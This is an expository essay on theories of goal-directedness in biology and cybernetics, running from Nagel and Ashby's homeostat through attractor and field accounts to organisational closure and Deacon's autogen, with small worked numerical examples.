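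An ordinary thermostat only approximates the matches that the arithmetic above requires. Suppose the outside temperature is E and the heating adds nine times the gap between 20 degrees and the room temperature T. Then T = E + 9(20 − T), which gives T = (E + 180)/10. The room settles at 19 degrees when it is 10 outside, and at 18 when it is 0 outside. It stays slightly too cold because the heating would stop if there were no error. Integral feedback, which engineers and some cells use, can close the gap by letting the correction build up for as long as the error lasts. Otherwise, one has to define the outcome as a band of temperatures, say from 17 to 21 degrees. The pairs of outside temperature and added heat (10, 9) and (0, 18) then both succeed, while the mismatched pairs (10, 18) and (0, 9) give 28 and 9 degrees and fail.

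### Braithwaite's causal chains

In 1953, Braithwaite described goal-directed behaviour in terms of causal chains. A system's initial inner state and the conditions it meets together determine a chain of events. For a given initial state, the set of all conditions under which the chain ends in a given outcome is what Braithwaite called the variancy. Behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member, and the larger the variancy, the more plastic the behaviour. For the heater with the outdoor sensor and a maximum of 25 degrees, the variancy consists of the outside temperatures from −5 to 20.

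Braithwaite's plasticity is close to Bertalanffy's equifinality, except that Braithwaite varied what the system encounters rather than the starting amounts inside it. Tugby points out that this could mean different environmental conditions, not just different places within one environment. A salmon that reaches its home stream in both warm and cold water, and past one dam or three, has plastic behaviour even if it always starts from the same spot in the ocean.

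Braithwaite thought that goals are most useful in explanation when we know a system's variancy (the range of conditions under which it reaches its goal) from experience and cannot work it out from the mechanism. Someone who has watched salmon for years can predict that the next one will get past a fallen tree without knowing how it navigates. This helps explain why people spoke of goals long before they understood any mechanism. But it also ties goals to past successes, so Braithwaite's account has trouble with goals that a system never reaches.

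Braithwaite's definition of plastic behaviour sets no condition on what happens on the way to the end. Rain that falls anywhere in a valley may run down hundreds of different channels into the same lake. This behaviour is plastic by his definition because many causal chains lead to one end, though none of them need include any correction.

### Nagel's definition

Nagel also required corrections. In 1977 he named his position the system-property view, because he took goal-directedness to be a present property of a system that depends on how its parts are organised. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, distinguishes two capacities that such a system must have. It has plasticity with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different causal paths. It has persistence if it makes compensating changes that keep it on course when disturbed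 within a certain range. A falcon released anywhere in a field shows plasticity by heading for prey, and persistence by changing direction if the prey runs. The snake's strike is plastic, since it catches frogs in many positions, but it is not persistent once it has begun.

Nagel had already worked out a formal version in 1961, which Tugby sets out in *Teleology*. Let S be a system and G a state that is distinctive of S rather than accidental. Each part of S that affects whether S is in G has a variable for its present condition. When S is in G, a primary variation is a change in one variable that would take S out of G if the others stayed the same. S is "directively organized" towards G if, whenever a primary variation within some range occurs, the other parts change in ways that keep S in G or move it back towards G. If the disturbance comes from outside S, one adds a variable for the environment.

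Nagel's example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. As Bedau explains it, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and both rates change when the animal drinks or sweats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kidneys remove 4 units an hour and the muscles release 4. Drinking then adds 6 units an hour. This is a primary variation, because the blood would become steadily more watery if nothing else changed. If the kidneys speed up to 8 units and the muscles slow down to 2, then 8 units enter and 8 leave, and the concentration stays the same. Rates of 9 for the kidneys and 3 for the muscles would also balance, so the system can reach the same state in more than one way.

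Nagel added a third requirement, which he took from Sommerhoff and called orthogonality. The variables that control the behaviour must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur at the same moment as any value of the others. No law of chemistry prevents the kidneys from removing 8 units while the muscles release 4, even though the blood would then gain 2 units an hour. In the heated room, orthogonality means that the mismatched pairs in the table are physically possible. A match is therefore due to the system's organisation, since the laws of nature alone would have allowed a mismatch.

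Nagel required the two rates to be independent only apart from the connections that the system itself provides. Without that qualification the requirement would be self-defeating, because a goal-directed system is supposed to make its variables match. In a healthy animal, for example, the two rates are not independent, because both respond to the water in the blood. Nagel illustrated the qualification with the Watt governor of a steam engine. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and spread further apart as it speeds up, which closes a valve so that less steam gets in. Once someone disconnects the governor, any speed of the engine is compatible with any spread of the arms. Nagel wanted orthogonality to exclude a marble in a bowl, but philosophers disagree about whether it does.

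This makes goal-directedness depend on which regularities count as laws. Nagel accepted that if the relation between the governor and the engine speed were itself a law of nature, the engine would no longer be goal-directed, even though it would move in the same way. Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* quotes a related admission from 1961, that people before Newton had regarded the fall of bodies and the rise of smoke as directed at goals, and that later physics reclassified them. Nagel left open whether the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis in how the systems are organised, which is hard to reconcile with the view that goal-directedness is a property of that organisation.

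Goal-directedness is also a matter of degree. Nagel counted a system as more directively organised than another if it could compensate for a wider range of primary variations. A human body, which sweats, shivers and narrows its blood vessels, can hold its temperature in conditions where a lizard of the same size could not. Braithwaite also allowed degrees, as did Rosenblueth and Wiener in a 1950 paper. None of them named a minimum range that a system needs to have a goal, and any particular number would be arbitrary.

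### What happens to purpose

Supporters of the view think it removes purpose from the definition because its terms refer only to states, changes and their causes. G can be any type of state, whether or not anybody wants it. A disturbance is anything that would prevent G if the system made no compensating changes, whether or not it is harmful. In 1945 the biologist E. S. Russell described persistence and the use of alternative means as the marks of directive activity, but he still spoke of goals and ends, words that Nagel could replace with the letter G.

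An experimenter can also look for plasticity and persistence without knowing what any part of the system is for, by putting the system in different situations and recording where it ends up. This matters for Nagel because he explained functions by goals. On his account, removing water is a function of the kidneys because it contributes to a state that the animal maintains. The explanation would be circular if identifying the goal required knowing the functions of the parts. Nagel held that descriptions in terms of ends and mechanisms differ only in whether they emphasize where a process finishes or what starts it.

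The definition cannot refer to a designer's intention, because intending something is already having a purpose, and the definition would then explain one kind of purpose by another. Defining goals by intention would also give the wrong results. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon might be organised to kill innocent people whom its designer never meant to harm. A homing device assembled by accident would also correct its course just as well as one built in a factory.

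The philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued in 1976 that the core idea of a goal involves wanting something, and that we extend this idea to processes whose inner causes are sufficiently like wants. Nagel replied that nothing in a tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire to become a frog. Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole but thinks Woodfield may still be right in a broader sense, if talk of goals in biology is partly anthropomorphic.

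The system-property view excludes natural selection for a different reason. Selection is part of a system's history, whereas the view concerns the system's present organisation. Including selection would not make the definition circular, because selection does not presuppose a purpose. Selection explains how salmon came to be organised as they are, just as an engineer's plans explain the organisation of a thermostat, which has no ancestors that selection could have favoured. On this view, an exact copy of a salmon that formed by chance this morning would have the same goals as the original.

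Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, rejects treating organisms and machines together in this way. A knife gets its purpose from its maker or user, whereas an organism directs itself towards its own growth and survival. Nahas argues that the 1943 paper blurred this distinction, that it inherited the confusion from earlier behaviourist psychology, and that a goal has to originate in an agent. The stray weapon partly answers this objection, because it shows that a machine can pursue something nobody wants it to pursue. But it shows only that the weapon's corrections converge on a victim, and Nahas disputes that this is enough to make the victim's death the weapon's own goal.

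### Feedback that changes its own rules

A correction helps only if it goes in the right direction. An automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, hinged surfaces on the wings, to oppose any roll. If a mechanic connects them the wrong way round, the device will keep making every roll worse. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) described a system that can recover from such a mistake, which he called ultrastable. Besides the ordinary loop, it has a second one, which Di Paolo (2006) calls a secondary feedback. When certain variables go past critical limits, the second loop changes the rules by which the first one works, and keeps changing them until the variables stay within the limits.

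Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate this. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled a current to the other three. Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, so the machine could respond in 390,625 different ways. Ashby took the settings at these positions from a table of random numbers. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch began to step from one position to the next. In a test with a single unit, the operator reversed a connection and the magnet ran out of control, but the first new setting brought it back. After a second reversal, three settings failed and the fourth worked. In another test, the operator tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable again when the operator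 removed it.

The homeostat further weakens Bertalanffy's argument that no program could cover every disturbance, because it adapted to reversed wires and glass fibres without instructions for either. Without instructions, though, the machine needs time to find a stable setting. If a fraction p of the settings are stable and the machine tries them at random, it needs 1/p attempts on average, which is four if one setting in four is stable and a million if one in a million is.

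Ashby proposed that animals learn in the same way. His first example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached in a tube. When grains of dye drift into its mouth, it bends aside, then reverses the current of water, then contracts into the tube, and finally breaks loose and swims away. Like the homeostat, it changes its behaviour until the trouble stops. But it usually tries these reactions in the same order, which suggests an inherited sequence more than a random search. Di Paolo notes that the mechanisms in real organisms remain to be specified. Ashby did say that an animal's critical limits must be narrower than the limits of survival, because the animal must change its behaviour before it dies.

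## Goals as attractors or as guiding fields

Nagel located goal-directedness in the way a system's parts are organised. Two later accounts keep his plasticity and persistence but explain them differently. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen identifies a goal with an attractor, which is a feature of the system's dynamics. Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock attribute plasticity and persistence to a large physical structure that surrounds the smaller thing and steers it.

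### The shape of the basin

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defines a goal as an attractor of a dynamical system far from equilibrium. This last condition, which other writers dispute, is meant to exclude cases such as a ball at rest at the bottom of a pit. Heylighen argues that an attractor and its basin explain all the marks of goal-directedness that earlier writers had proposed: equifinality, plasticity, persistence, negative feedback and concerted action, in which many parts work together towards one outcome.

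The word "basin" comes from geography, and Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, compares attractors to lakes and trajectories to the rivers that feed them. Each point on the land stands for a complete state of the system. Rain that falls anywhere in the basin ends up in the same lake (equifinality), by many different streams (plasticity). A drop that the wind carries to another slope in the same basin still reaches the lake (persistence). Because the land slopes towards the lake, water pushed a short way out of it flows back, as in negative feedback.

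The edge of the basin sets an exact limit on persistence. In the population equation from the section on Bertalanffy, a full population recovers from any loss under 70 per cent and dies out after a larger one.

Concerted action is harder to derive from geometry, because it requires parts that influence one another as well as a wide basin. A system can have a wide basin even if its parts don't interact. For example, the ten separate vessels in the section on Bertalanffy, taken together, form one system with a single attractor whose basin contains every possible starting state, yet no vessel affects any other. The system's return to the attractor looks like cooperation because it restores a whole combination of values, but each vessel reaches its own value independently.

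Disturbances can push a real system out of an attractor, so Heylighen uses a looser notion in *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014). He defines the attractiveness of a region as the probability that the system will enter it minus the probability that it will leave. He compares an attractor to a valley, which is easy to enter if it is wide and hard to leave if it is deep.

Bertalanffy's mathematics gave no reason to expect wide basins. In Center Leo Apostel's *A Research Story*, Heylighen's research group suggests that repeated disturbances knock a system out of narrow basins until it lands in a wide one and stays there. Suppose a network has two attractors, whose basins cover 90 and 10 per cent of its possible states, and occasional shocks put it in a random state. It will spend about 90 per cent of its time in the wider basin, even though nothing selected that basin for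 being useful. The group presents this as a hypothesis and does not yet know what conditions produce networks with wide basins.

### Goals in a chemical network

In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) study systems whose parts influence one another. They use chemical organisation theory, which describes a system as a reaction network, made up of a list of species and a list of reactions that turn some combinations of species into others. The species can be molecules, animals or anything else that follows such rules.

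A set of species is closed if the reactions among its members produce nothing outside the set. For example, the set {a, b} is not closed if a and b react to form c. A set is self-maintaining if all its reactions can run, at some combination of rates, without a net loss of any species. A set can fail this condition even if some reaction makes each of its species. For example, two units of a might turn into one of b, and one of b back into one of a. Then 8 units of a make 4 of b, which turn back into only 4 of a, so both species dwindle.

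In this theory, an organisation is a set of species that is both closed and self-maintaining. The species present at any fixed point of a network form an organisation, so a researcher can rule out many possible end states from the list of reactions, without solving any differential equations. However, a network may contain an organisation and never reach a fixed point. In *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes*, Veloz adds that the theory does not assume in advance which part of the network is "the system", and that any organisation within it can count as one.

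Busseniers and colleagues define a perturbation as any influence on the system, an action as the system's response, and a goal as whatever remains stable as perturbations and actions vary. For a single species, the reactions that consume it are perturbations, the reactions that produce it are actions, and its goal is to remain present. In a self-maintaining set, all the species can reach this goal together. Perturbations can change the amounts of the species, the rates of the reactions, or which species and reactions the system contains.

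One of their examples has three species and four reactions. With rate constants chosen for easy arithmetic, it runs as follows:

- a turns into b, at a rate equal to a
- b turns into a, at a rate of 3b
- b produces x without being used up, at a rate of 6b
- a destroys x without being used up, at a rate of a times x

The set {a, b, x} is closed because its reactions produce only a, b and x. The first two reactions are those of the sealed vessel in the section on Bertalanffy. If a and b add up to 12 units, they settle at 9 of a and 3 of b. The amount of x then changes at the rate

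dx/dt = 6b − ax = 18 − 9x

and settles at 2. If a and b add up to 20 units, they settle at 15 and 5, and the rate becomes 30 − 15x, which again brings x to 2. Only the ratio of b to a matters for x, and the first two reactions keep that ratio steady whatever the total. At these values production replaces every species as fast as it disappears, so the set is also self-maintaining.

| Perturbation | What it changes | Where x settles |
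|---|---|---|
| Add 5 units of x | Amounts | 2 |
| Double the total of a and b | Amounts | 2 |
| Double the rate at which b produces x | Rates | 4 |
| Stop b from producing x | List of reactions | 0 |
| Stop b from turning into a | List of reactions | Nowhere, as x grows without limit |

Unlike the ten vessels, this network has one part that shields another from changes in the total. But x does not return to 2 when a rate changes, just as the leaking tank settled at a new level when the leak widened. Busseniers and colleagues reply that something else is preserved, since x is still produced as fast as it is destroyed. This is true of every steady state by definition, so it does little to distinguish this network from others.

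It is also hard to express Heylighen's own definition of a goal in the theory. The balance between a and b can be an ordinary equilibrium, whereas x stays at 2 only as long as something supplies new material. The reaction rules don't distinguish these cases because they leave out energy. Busseniers and colleagues say that the theory still needs a measure of entropy. An organisation also doesn't have to involve any activity. If the vessel contains only x, no reaction occurs and nothing is lost, so {x} is an organisation too.

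Heylighen's group takes two positions on when an organisation has a goal. Center Leo Apostel's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)* treats every organisation as directed at self-maintenance from the moment it exists. *A Research Story* is stricter and counts only resilient organisations, which survive disturbances. It excludes convection cells, the circular currents that form in a liquid heated from below, because a small drop in the temperature difference may destroy them. The stricter position fits ordinary usage better, but the group cannot yet say how wide a basin has to be, so it lacks a threshold, as Nagel did.

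### Direction from outside

Busseniers and colleagues illustrate goal-directedness by contrasting a leaf blown by the wind with a boat that zigzags against the wind. In their view, only the boat is goal-directed. Babcock and McShea use a similar pair, a crumpled piece of paper in the wind and an organism moving upwind, but place both on a single scale. The wind directs the paper almost completely. It also acts on the organism, but the organism's internal structures direct its movement more strongly.

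Their field theory explains persistence and plasticity by the relation between a small entity and a large one that contains it. They define a field as any physical structure that extends through space and influences smaller entities anywhere within it. Their examples include the earth's magnetic field, the sound from a ship that surrounds a homing torpedo, and an advertising campaign. The field is large enough to direct an entity from almost any starting point, which accounts for plasticity. It is also still present after the entity strays and can direct it back, which accounts for persistence.

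Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, distinguish three levels: the field, the entity it directs, and the mechanisms inside the entity. In a sunflower that follows the sun, internal mechanisms turn the flower head, but they depend on sunlight for information about where the sun is. Dung beetles roll balls of dung away from the pile in a straight line, using the Milky Way to keep their direction at night. When experimenters fitted them with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles lost their way, although their nerves and muscles were unchanged.

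This removes the appearance of backward causation in a different way from Heylighen's account. On his Duke University page, McShea explains that the apparent magic of such systems is a matter of space, not time. The sunflower seems to be drawn towards something it has not yet reached, and in a sense it is, but the sunlight that draws it already surrounds it.

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, relate this to a distinction they trace to Aristotle. He held that a bed gets its end from the carpenter, who is outside it, while an oak gets its end from its own inner nature. They argue that the idea of inner natures eventually led to the idea of vital forces, and that external direction is the only legitimate kind for oaks as well as beds. They see Mayr's genetic program as another attempt to put the source of direction inside the organism.

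"Outside" means outside the thing being directed, which may be a part of an organism. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) give the example of a young fruit fly embryo, where gradients of messenger RNA span the whole body. The concentration at each place guides the division into segments and determines where the head and limbs will form. Every cell has the same genome, so a cell's genes carry no information about where in the embryo it is. The gradient provides that information, which fills a gap in Mayr's account.

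However, the cells themselves secrete the substances that make up the gradient. If an experimenter cuts an embryo in two, the cells of each half have to produce a suitable gradient to guide them. Field theory explains how a gradient can direct a cell, but not why the right gradient forms again after the cut.

Hormones raise a similar difficulty. Babcock and McShea describe how the hypothalamus, a region of the brain, directs the thyroid gland through a hormone, while the thyroid directs the hypothalamus through other hormones. Each organ creates a field for the other, and together they hold the body's metabolism steady. But neither field alone determines the metabolic level, which depends, as an attractor of the whole loop would, on how strongly each organ responds to the other.

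### Room to stray

Babcock and McShea also require that a field leave the things inside it some freedom. A ball released anywhere in a funnel reaches the bottom, even if bumps deflect it on the way, and they count the ball as slightly teleological. If the same ball drops down a tube barely wider than itself, it cannot stray, and they say it is no longer teleological. A goal-directed thing must be able to leave its path, but the field must have enough influence to bring it back.

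The departure can be caused by an object about the size of the entity, as when a grain of sand knocks a bacterium off course, or by a second field, as when an ocean current carries a torpedo away from the sound of its target. Babcock and McShea reserve the term autonomous freedom for departures whose causes lie within the entity. For example, a self-driving car follows a route from a satellite navigation system, but its own sensors and software make it swerve around a pothole. Someone who knew only the route would take the swerve for noise. During the swerve, the car is free of the navigation system, although physical causes still determine everything it does.

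They illustrate a lack of freedom with a torpedo that goes straight to its target. If goal-directedness requires freedom, this suggests that a flawless torpedo is less goal-directed than a clumsy one, which is hard to believe. The tube example suggests a better reading, that the entity only needs to be able to deviate. The flawless torpedo would have corrected its course if a current had pushed it aside, whereas the ball in the tube never has anything to correct. But on this reading, freedom adds little to persistence, which already presupposes that deviations are possible.

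Babcock and McShea include the ball in the funnel partly because they think we sense a trace of purpose in it that the ball in the tube lacks. More importantly, they want to identify a structure common to all goal-directed systems, and the ball has that structure because it is a small thing inside a large field that guides it. They call a ball in a bowl only minimally goal-directed because it is so simple. Even rain on the sloping bank of a lake qualifies, since the bank is a solid field that sends the water back. Heylighen's definition excludes the ball, and would exclude the rain if the lake were simply the place where water comes to rest.

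Babcock and McShea respond to the charge that their concept of a field covers too much by saying that it is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism. This is a weak defence, because nobody uses the presence of a mechanism to distinguish goal-directed systems, such as woodpeckers, from others, such as pendulums. Their own examples show the problem. McShea and Babcock say that a thrown ball lacks persistence because it does not return to its path after a gust of wind. But it still reaches the ground, just as the ball in the funnel reaches the bottom, so whether it is persistent depends on whether one takes the outcome to be the path or the ground.

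### Putting numbers on persistence and plasticity

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it should be measurable. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) note that philosophers have long sought necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness without reaching a consensus. Lee and McShea postpone that search and propose quantitative measures so that biologists can compare systems as different as migrating cells and motivated people.

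As a hypothetical example of scoring plasticity and persistence, suppose we release 100 bacteria at points all over a dish with sugar at its centre. If 90 move inwards, the plasticity is 0.9. If we then turn those 90 around and 60 are heading inwards again a minute later, the persistence is 60/90, or about 0.67. A ball in a smooth bowl would score 1 on both measures. These scores would rank the ball above the bacterium, although Babcock and McShea consider the ball only minimally goal-directed. To justify their ranking, a measure would also have to account for complexity or the variety of disturbances a system can overcome.

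In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) measured recovery in much more detail. They used Lenia, a computer simulation in which every cell of a grid changes according to the same local rule. Some patterns, which researchers call creatures, keep their shape as they travel across the grid. Cool and colleagues treat each creature as an attractor. They took 5,400 snapshots of each of four undisturbed creatures and recorded how much its pattern of active cells varied. They counted a creature as recovered from a disturbance once its pattern was back within this range.

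The disturbance was a patch of three by three cells from which the surrounding cells received no information. Cool and colleagues placed it at each point of a creature's body in turn. One creature usually died when the patch was near its front. Another never died, though some patches turned it into a different pattern or made it grow without limit. Many creatures that recovered their shape continued in a new direction, and large turns occurred only after long recoveries in which the shape was badly distorted.

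These creatures are persistent in shape but not in heading. In Heylighen's terms, the attractor contains the same shape at every position and heading, so a creature that turns stays within the attractor and has no deviation to correct. A persistence score therefore means little unless the outcome is specified.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

A bacterium swims in a straight line for a while, tumbles, and then sets off in a random new direction. If the sugar concentration is rising as it swims, it waits longer before the next tumble, so on average it drifts towards the sugar. Suppose it can swim only towards the sugar or away from it, at 20 micrometres a second, and that runs towards the sugar last two seconds and runs away from it last one. An average pair of runs then takes it 40 micrometres forwards and 20 back, a gain of 20 micrometres in three seconds.

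In field theory, the gradient directs the bacterium by lengthening the runs that go the right way. The bacterium tumbles and takes each new direction autonomously. If a grain of sand turns it around, it recovers as long as it is still within the gradient.

Heylighen's definition applies only if the state of the system includes the bacterium's position. The attractor is then the region around the highest concentration, and the basin includes all the places from which the bacterium tends to get there. Because the bacterium moves partly at random, it can wander out again, so attractiveness describes the case better than a strict attractor. Swimming also uses energy, which keeps the system far from equilibrium. The basin and the gradient cover almost the same part of the dish, and the two accounts make the same predictions about where the bacterium will go.

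They differ over what provides the direction. A mutant bacterium that lengthened its runs when the sugar concentration fell would move away from the sugar in the same gradient that a normal one follows toward it. Babcock and McShea write that "it is always and only the field that directs", but the field cannot explain this difference. It carries information about where the sugar is, while the mechanism inside the cell determines whether the cell approaches or retreats. Although Babcock and McShea call such mechanisms crucial and say that a field is necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness, the mutant shows that the mechanism does more than help the cell follow directions from outside.

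The attractor account easily explains the mutant, because the mutation changes the equations so that the peak is no longer an attractor. But the attractor is a property of the bacterium and the gradient together, so the mathematics alone doesn't show that the goal is the bacterium's. In field theory, by contrast, the first step is to identify the entity that the field directs.

Anyone using the attractor account must also decide which attractor is the goal. Busseniers and colleagues treat survival and reproduction as the overall goal of evolved systems, and things like finding food as subsidiary goals. The bacterium's internal chemistry has its own steady state, which it can maintain only by feeding. If the dish contains a sugar that the bacterium can detect but not digest, it will climb to the highest concentration and starve there. In field theory, its goal is still the high concentration.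 In the attractor account, the goal could be either the place where the bacterium ends up or the internal state it fails to maintain. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which draws on both Heylighen and Veloz, ties goals to the internal state by defining goal-directedness as the tendency of an autonomous organisation to maintain, restore or create the conditions it needs to stay viable. By that definition, the starving bacterium has not reached its goal.

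## Goals as the self-maintenance of organisms

The bacterium that starves on a sugar it cannot digest raises the question of why survival should count as its goal. Supporters of the organisational approach, a position in the philosophy of biology, answer that an organism exists only because its activity helps to produce the conditions it needs to exist. They identify the organism's goal with those conditions. Nagel's G could be any state that a system's corrections preserve, whereas on the organisational approach one goal follows from being an organism. Science can study that goal like any other feature of living things.

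### Kant's organised beings

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Kant describes a natural product whose parts "produce themselves together, one from the other" and thereby produce a whole (quoted in Mossio, Bich and Moreno, 2013). Each part exists through the others and for the others, so it is both an end and a means. The parts of a machine also serve one another, but without producing one another. Montévil and Mossio (2015) point out in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* that a computer's components stay intact when someone takes it apart, while the parts of an organism depend on the whole for their existence.

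Kant thought that people have to judge organisms in this way, but that natural science could never show a whole shaping its own parts. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that science can show this. They argue that an organism's goal, unlike a knife's, is its own existence.

### From constraints to closure

Bertalanffy had emphasised that organisms are open to matter and energy. In 1967 the psychologist Jean Piaget added that they are also closed, in the sense that their parts could not exist without one another. Montévil and Mossio try to say exactly what is closed. They distinguish processes, in which matter and energy change, from constraints, which steer a process without being changed by it. Something is a constraint on the process that turns A into B, at a given time scale, if it meets two conditions:

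1. A turns into B differently under its influence than without it.
2. The features that make this difference stay the same while the process runs.

An enzyme speeds up a reaction. It changes briefly when it binds to its target but returns to its original state by the end of the reaction, and in the long run it falls apart. It is therefore a constraint at the time scale of the reaction, but not at much shorter or longer ones. The heart seems to break the second condition because it gives energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio reply that this energy comes from chemical fuel in the heart's cells, and that this fuel is part of the process. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which directs the release of the energy and is the same after a beat as before it.

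Constraint A depends on constraint B if B steers a process that produces features A needs for its role. For example, enzymes depend on ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins in a cell, because ribosomes build enzymes without being used up. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on another member, each member has another that depends on it, and the set does not split into two separate closed sets.

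In a much simplified cell, ribosomes assemble enzymes, the enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds in the materials from which new ribosomes form. The cell lives under a stone that shelters it from the current, and it sheds a pigment that shades the water below.

| Constraint | Depends on | What in the cell depends on it | In the closed set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes | Membrane | Enzymes | Yes |
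| Enzymes | Ribosomes | Membrane | Yes |
| Membrane | Enzymes | Ribosomes | Yes |
| Stone | Nothing in the cell | The whole cell | No |
| Pigment | Enzymes | Nothing | No |

Closure identifies which constraints belong to the cell. It does not make the cell independent, because the cell still needs food and may still need the stone.

Many natural cycles fail this test. Sea water becomes cloud, rain, river and sea again, but each stage is only the raw material of the next. The sun and the ground direct the flow, and the water produces neither. Feedback is not enough either. As *The Triadic Principle of Biology* notes, two things that influence each other form a closed organisation only if they also produce and maintain the constraints they need to operate. A thermostat and a heater regulate each other, but neither builds or repairs the other. The vessel containing only x, from the previous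 section, also fails because nothing in it produces anything.

Bertalanffy's equations treat the conditions that fix a steady state as given, whereas closure concerns what produces those conditions. In the leaking tank, the tap and the hole fix the steady state, and the water makes neither. In a growing rat, the constants E and k depend on a gut and on enzymes that the rat itself builds and renews.

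### How survival becomes a norm

Supporters of the approach use closure to define functions. According to *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, a trait has a function if it exerts a constraint that helps to maintain the organisation, constraints in the organisation maintain the trait, and the organisation is closed. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it sustains the organs that sustain the heart. The noise of the heartbeat sustains nothing, so it is not a function. Unlike the standard account based on natural selection, this definition does not refer to ancestors. Mossio and Bich argue that selection cannot be the most basic source of purpose, because it presupposes organisms that can already keep themselves alive and reproduce.

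The norm arises because an organism's parts decay. Enzymes disintegrate and membranes need repair, so an organism, unlike a stone, must keep renewing its parts to continue existing. Philosophers in this tradition call such an existence precarious. A heart that pumps too slowly to supply the organs that maintain it falls short of a standard set by the body's own organisation, whatever an observer may want from it. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, add that the standard depends on the state of the rest of the body. For example, someone who has drunk enough over the past two hours can safely drink less over the next five, provided that the weather is not hot.

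The attractor account provides no such standard. If a goal is simply an attractor, then whatever state a system ends up in was its goal, and the system can never fail. Barandiaran and Rama point out that the ultimate goal of every living thing would then be to die.

However, survival alone is a coarse standard, because an organism is either alive or dead. Di Paolo made this criticism of autopoiesis, the theory Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the early 1970s, in which a living system is a network of processes that continually produces itself. García-Valdecasas recounts in *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) that Di Paolo thought an organism must also have access to where it stands relative to the limit of survival, so that it can respond to a threat before it dies. Ashby's critical limits had met the same need.

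García-Valdecasas objects that closure shows only that some parts are necessary for others. Hearts are also necessary for heart attacks, yet causing heart attacks is not their function. This example fails because heart attacks do not help to maintain the heart, so they do not meet the first condition for a function. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an activity has a purpose only if it is done for the good of someone or something, and closure does not establish that anything benefits. We can infer from closure what an organism must do to survive, but not that survival is good for it.

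Other critics think closure includes too much. In *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, Rider replies to one of them, the philosopher Justin Garson, that closure is a deliberately simplified model and should not be judged as an exact definition. This defends closure as a research tool, but Mossio and Bich want it to show that organisms really have purposes, and a useful simplification may not be enough for that.

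Montévil and Mossio exclude some unwanted cases by requiring direct dependence. Hunters and cooks in a human group need one another, but other processes come between the hunt and the maintenance of anyone's body, so the group does not form one closed system. Mossio and Bich leave open whether simpler physical structures, such as convection cells, constrain themselves, but accept that any that do also have purposes.

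### The autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon thinks that convection cells have no purposes, because they undermine themselves. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) argue that the currents in a heated liquid carry heat away faster than a still liquid would, which reduces the temperature difference that drives them. The currents stop unless someone keeps heating the liquid. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call such processes terminal, along with the fall of a stone and the dissolving of sugar in tea, because external conditions set the point at which they end. Living things need self-organising processes, which create local order, but must keep these processes from reaching that point.

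Deacon and García-Valdecasas propose that two such processes could hold each other back. Their simplest model is the autogen, a hypothetical structure that resembles a virus but needs no host. It works as follows:

1. Molecule A speeds up the formation of molecule B, and B speeds up the formation of A. Left alone, both multiply until their raw materials run low and they drift apart.
2. Another kind of molecule fits together into a closed shell, much as a crystal grows. Left alone, the shell may stop growing before it closes, because it uses up the loose shell molecules around it.
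3. Shell molecules are a by-product of the reactions that make A and B. Shells therefore tend to form where A and B are multiplying fastest, and to enclose them.
4. Inside the shell, A and B cannot drift apart. No raw materials reach them, so they stop multiplying before they exhaust the supply outside.
5. If the shell breaks in a place with enough raw materials, A and B start multiplying again, new shell molecules form, and the shell closes. If the pieces scatter, two autogens may result.

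Deacon and García-Valdecasas call the closed shell a target state because it preserves both processes' ability to start again. They also use the model to argue against Babcock and McShea's field theory, agreeing that conditions outside each process direct it. But in the autogen, each process creates the crucial conditions for the other, so the direction comes from within the whole.

An organism's organisation can persist while all its molecules are replaced. García-Valdecasas takes this organised whole to be the missing beneficiary, the thing the repairs are for.

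The model supports part of this by showing how two processes without goals could together restore a structure that neither would preserve alone. García-Valdecasas relies on a principle that self-organising systems produce entropy as fast as they can, but the argument needs only the weaker premise that each process uses up what drives it.

The autogen is a poor example of a precarious existence, though, because once closed it is inert and needs no work to persist. Heylighen's definition would not count the closed shell as a goal, since nothing is keeping it far from equilibrium. The five steps would also run the same way if nothing benefited, so calling the restored whole a beneficiary adds nothing to them. García-Valdecasas faults the organisational approach for assuming that organisms have a good of their own, but his own theory seems to need the same assumption.

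### Goals within a life

Most of what animals do doesn't immediately affect their survival, so Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour as well as to metabolism. They suggest that when an animal repeats a habit, it reinforces the conditions in its nerves, muscles and surroundings that make the habit likely to recur. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but a web of habits that support one another forms an identity, and the highest goal of behaviour is to maintain that web.

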